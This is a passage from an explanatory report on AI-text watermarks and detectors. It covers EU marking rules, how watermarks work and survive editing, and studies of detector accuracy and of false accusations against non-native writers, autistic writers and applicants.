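| Adaptive | 10% | 4% | 18% |

Removing a watermark without harming the text was therefore much harder than the theorem might suggest. But the averages include methods that almost never worked, and a sensible attacker would choose the best one. The success rates depend on the detector's threshold, which was low enough to flag about 2% of unmarked texts. With a higher threshold, the detector would miss more of the altered texts. The human review may also overstate the damage, because even an equally good text will sometimes lose a comparison by chance.

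An attack's success rate also depends on how good the reworded text has to be. Sadasivan and colleagues' rewording defeated a watermark detector far more often, but their raters judged only whether the result was well written, which is an easier test than whether it was at least as good as the original.

The judges were models from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are the part of the reply most likely to become outdated. Zhang and colleagues expect judges to improve along with models, reasoning that checking an answer is no harder than writing one. Harel-Canada and colleagues suspect that checking may be harder than writing for LLMs, because they learn from polished text and rarely see drafts with corrections. But they accept that better judges could make the attacks viable.

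### Text watermarks in use

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required AI providers to mark the text their systems generate since 2 August 2026, as Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* explains. The mark must be machine-readable. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the company Switas. The Act exempts AI that only assists with standard editing, as CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, points out.

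The Act requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible. It does not require a strong watermark. A study for the European Commission (2026) counts "resilience to editing" as part of robustness, and how hard the mark is to forge as part of reliability.

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, now watermarks text worldwide. In early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for all 19 models in its table, although six older ones may not carry them reliably under some settings. The company uses a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. Google has used SynthID-Text on its Gemini models for two years, according to *Google Is Not Going to Stop Ranking Your Claude-Assisted Content*, an article by the marketing agency Seer Interactive.

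SynthID-Text has no fixed preference for particular words. A model normally uses a random number to choose among suitable next words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the watermark replaces this number with one computed from the key and the preceding words. Anthropic compares this to playing a board game with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look just as random, but anyone who knows the digits can recognise them afterwards.

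Anthropic expects the mark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. A detected mark shows only that Claude was probably involved. If Claude corrects a few commas in a student's essay, the mark will probably be too faint to detect. But if a student writes an essay in Spanish and Claude translates it, Claude chooses every English word and the whole text carries the mark. A teacher who treated the mark as proof of cheating would then accuse a student who wrote the original without AI.

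OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (October 2026) calls text watermarking an early technology with "significant limitations". The company planned to start watermarking eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU within weeks, and to let API customers worldwide opt in (Sharma (2026), in *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark*). At a target false positive rate of 1%, its detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages, but only 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words (Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). Kirchenbauer and colleagues caught 98.4% of unedited texts of the same length at a far lower false positive rate, although with a different model.

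Both companies restrict access to their detectors. Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview to selected organisations, including regulators, fact-checkers, researchers and educational institutions. Its key cannot identify text from another company's model, so a school would need a separate detector for each provider.

Outsiders cannot easily verify even that a model watermarks its text. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried a published test that needs no key on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. None of ten versions of the test found a watermark. A redesigned test found a shift in word choice that was absent from two Claude models then listed as not watermarked. However, Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals were spread unevenly across conditions. The result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance.

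## Tests on real writing: current accuracy and false accusations

A teacher or editor usually has no watermark key and must rely on a detector that works from the wording alone. The best-known study of how such detectors classify human writing is *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). It tested seven detectors on 91 essays for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by US eighth-graders. The detectors included GPTZero, Originality.ai and a classifier that OpenAI had trained on GPT-2's output. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum and dated from 2020 or earlier, so it is safe to assume that people wrote them.

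On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one.

The 98% figure is the share of essays that at least one of the seven detectors got wrong, not the false positive rate of a single detector. Adding more detectors can raise this share but not lower it. A teacher who tries one detector after another until one flags the essay runs this larger risk of a false accusation. Waiting for all seven to agree is safer, but less so than if the detectors had made their mistakes independently. In that case, all seven would have wrongly flagged about three essays at most. Most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, which probably explains why they so often made the same mistakes.

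Liang and colleagues traced the errors to low perplexity. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler grammar, which makes their wording easier for a language model to predict. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. The researchers then had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, and the average false positive rate fell from 61.2% to 11.8%. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the share flagged rose from 5.2% to 56.7%.

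The TOEFL result is the more convincing of the two. The detectors flagged far fewer of those essays, even though ChatGPT's involvement should have made them look more like AI text. The simplified American essays contained ChatGPT's wording, so flagging them was not clearly a mistake.

The study was small, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge. The two groups of writers differed in age, country and assignment as well as language, so the gap between 61% and 5% cannot be attributed to language alone. The study tested the detector versions that were online on 15 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release.

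### Later studies of false flags

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared 135,389 pairs of documents from an editing service to isolate the effect of language. Each pair consisted of a non-native writer's manuscript and the same manuscript after a native speaker had edited it. One of the authors works for Wordvice, a company that sells such editing.

The study tested 13 publicly available detectors, none of them commercial. On unedited manuscripts from before ChatGPT, false positive rates ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for a method based on average token rank. Three other simple methods, which also use only token statistics, had rates less than one percentage point below 100%.

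The choice of threshold explains much of those extreme rates. Park and colleagues converted every detector's score to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5. For the method that uses average log probability, this flags every text with a perplexity below about 148. Most ordinary prose falls below that level, and GPTZero's original rule of thumb put the dividing line at 85. The 0% for Binoculars doesn't show that it can detect AI text, because the study included none, and a detector that never flagged anything would have had the same result. In the tests by Adam and colleagues, Binoculars did no better than guessing on scientific abstracts.

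Comparing the original and edited versions of each text depends less on the threshold. Editing raised the false positive rate of Fast-DetectGPT from 25.2% to 31.6%, but lowered that of MAGE, a trained detector, from 16.7% to 7.6%. If non-native phrasing were the general cause of false flags, editing should have lowered both. Park and colleagues suggest that professional editing makes prose more predictable, which makes detectors based on token probabilities more likely to flag it. The shifts were large enough to matter in practice for only seven of the 13 detectors.

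Autistic writers have also reported frequent false accusations. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through OpenAI's 2019 detector for GPT-2 text. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. After they cut every post to 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. Perplexity did not explain the gap, since it was about the same in both groups. The evidence is weak because Chambers and Kelley had to guess who was autistic from the forums people posted in, AI may have written some of the recent posts, and they tested only one outdated detector.

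Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) come closest to repeating the 2023 test with a current commercial detector. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, they ran GPTZero on 7,462 applications to a US master's programme in public policy, each with five essays. In the three admissions cycles before applicants could have made much use of ChatGPT, GPTZero marked almost no essays as AI-written with high confidence. They found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English exam.

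Garland recommended this kind of direct measurement, group by group. Liang's 2026 doctoral dissertation, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, still presents the 2023 results as evidence of systematic bias. They are good evidence about early 2023 detectors, but the admissions data suggest that at least one of the seven detectors has since improved a great deal. It is unclear how far this improvement extends to weaker writers, because applicants to a competitive American programme probably write better English than most people who take the TOEFL. GPTZero gave the researchers free access to its detector.

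### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared three commercial detectors with an older open-source one called RoBERTa, which had learned from GPT-2's output. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés, and had four LLMs write passages of matching content and length. With every detector's threshold at 0.5, the results were:

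| Detector | False positive rate | True positive rate, lowest and highest of four LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 97.3% to 98.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 97.1% to 99.8% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 62.7% to 97.3% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 98.2% to 99.5% |

RoBERTa caught nearly all the AI text only because it flagged nearly everything. Someone who tried a free detector like it and someone who paid for Pangram could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether detection works. Even the commercial detectors did worse on very short texts. Pangram wrongly flagged 2.5% of human-written restaurant reviews under 50 words, and GPTZero wrongly flagged 3.3%.

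Pangram is a trained detector that does not use perplexity. Its maker repeatedly looks for human texts that it misclassifies and trains it further on them, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the three commercial detectors on 495 passages that established writers had published before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. Each detector flagged at least 295 of 297 passages that newer LLMs had written from a short, plain request.

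General-purpose LLMs can now detect AI-generated text too. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave a model one document at a time and asked it to judge separately who wrote the prose and who supplied the ideas. The model quoted its evidence and estimated AI's share of each from 0 to 1, and a share of at least 0.5 counted as AI. It had no internet access and no examples to compare the document with.

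The test covered about 36,000 documents from 24 public datasets, including student essays and peer reviews. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. This ability is recent, as accuracy at judging prose on a smaller sample rose from 55% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2.

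One of the researchers works at Pangram and another at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. The models could have seen the public datasets during training, although their accuracy on 200 newer stories was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. If a detector makes no errors on 9,687 texts, its actual false positive rate on similar texts is unlikely to exceed about 0.03%. For the 495 passages in Epoch AI's test, that limit is about 0.6%.

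Desai and colleagues' test found a true positive rate of 97% with almost no false positives. By the inequality behind Sadasivan and colleagues' theorem, this implies a total variation distance (TV) of at least about 0.97 between the human and AI texts in that test. That figure does not apply to AI text that someone has tried to disguise. When Epoch AI had LLMs imitate particular authors, the three detectors missed between 10% and 18% of the passages. They missed 24% to 29% of the imitations of scientific writing, compared with 1% to 5% for fiction.

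### Where accuracy falls

Nearly all of the best results are for English. Desai and colleagues excluded other languages from their false-positive count because they suspected that some of those texts were machine translations. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) needed to measure AI text in many languages and found that detectors' accuracy varied by language. On a multilingual benchmark, Binoculars caught only about 15% of the non-English AI text, so they used it only for English pages.

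Error rates also depended on the type of website. An open version of Pangram produced fewer false positives than Binoculars on government and university sites but more on commercial ones. Visokay and colleagues therefore corrected for each detector's errors separately for each language and type of site before estimating that 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

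Text that a person wrote and an AI then edited causes a different problem, because people disagree about the right answer. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Neither detector flagged any of the originals from 2013 to 2015. The researchers then had an LLM improve the prose of every abstract:

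| Abstracts after AI editing | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Originals from 2013–15 | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| Originals from 2023–25 | 80.1% | 48.5% |

Karr and colleagues treat this editing as a stand-in for help that many institutions allow, and regard the flags as a danger to honest writers. But the LLM could reword sentences as well as correct grammar, so a detector that flags the result has correctly found an AI's wording, though whether the writer broke a rule depends on the institution.

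Detector makers and test-set builders define AI text differently. Desai and colleagues used datasets that label a human text as AI prose if an LLM has edited it at all. In the lightest case, the LLM changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram labels text "AI-assisted" only above a certain amount of editing, so Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on these texts. GPTZero's "AI written" class includes human text that an AI has rewritten. Flagging the same lightly edited essay can therefore count as a correct detection in one study and a false accusation in another.

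The disagreement also makes recent writing hard to use as a test. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 14.9% of the unaltered abstracts from 2023 to 2025, including 26.6% of those in theology and 2.1% of those in chemistry. Some of the writers may have used AI, but nobody knows how many. Abstracts with more long words and academic vocabulary tended to score higher, so style may account for part of the difference between fields.

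Accuracy can fall furthest on AI text that someone has rewritten to avoid detection. In tests by Karr and colleagues, Pangram and GPTZero missed more than 96% of such text, although Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram largely unaffected by a different rewriting method.

### What a flag can prove

Accusations continue even though detectors have improved. In *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, Johnston (2026) reported for the US broadcaster NPR in October that editors are using imperfect detectors to weed out machine-written submissions, and that writers who say they were falsely accused do not know what triggered the result. In a 2023 survey cited by Chambers and Kelley, 10% of US teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. The share was twice as high among Black teenagers as among white and Latino teenagers. These figures are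 self-reported.

Suppose a detector flags 97% of AI-written texts and 0.03% of human-written ones. If AI wrote 1 in 100 of the English texts an editor receives, about 3% of the flags would be wrong. If AI wrote 20 in 100, about 0.1% of the flags would be wrong. A flag from one of the best detectors is therefore strong evidence that an AI produced much of the wording, provided the text is long, in English, and similar to those in the tests.

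A flag from Pangram is much weaker evidence of misconduct where writers are allowed to use AI for editing. Suppose a journal receives 100 abstracts, of which 10 were written from scratch by AI, 40 were written by people and polished with AI, and 50 were written without AI. At the rates Karr and colleagues measured, Pangram would flag about 10 of the first group, 32 of the second and none of the third. About three-quarters of the flagged abstracts would come from people who wrote the original text themselves. If the journal forbade AI polishing, all 42 flags would be correct.

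Karr and colleagues point out that a detector's score cannot show how much of the thinking was the author's. Frontier LLMs may be able to help. In Desai and colleagues' sample, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to a person in 99.3% of the texts where AI had written or polished the prose. But it also credited a person with the ideas in about 11% of the entirely AI-generated texts.

Detectors also give an accused writer little evidence to dispute. A plagiarism checker points to a source that anyone can compare with the essay, while most AI detectors return only a label and a score. LLMs do explain their verdicts, but the explanation may not be the real reason for the verdict. Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date in the text as evidence that the text was older than LLMs in 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts. But when Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 documents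 to 2026, at most four of its verdicts on the prose changed, no more than when they simply reran the test.

Readers without a detector are even less reliable. In the admissions study, five admissions officers guessed which essays were AI-written. Measured against GPTZero's verdicts, their guesses had an AUROC of 0.70, and GPTZero classed about a third of the essays they suspected as human-written. The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for writing quality and GPTZero's verdict.

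In May 2026, critics accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. *Granta*, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and many people mocked the magazine for doing so. The organisers later cleared the author. Desai and colleagues think *Granta* was only a few months too early in asking a model, given how well newer ones detect AI writing. Karr and colleagues would still want anyone investigating a flagged text to look at drafts and revision histories, and to ask the author to explain the work.
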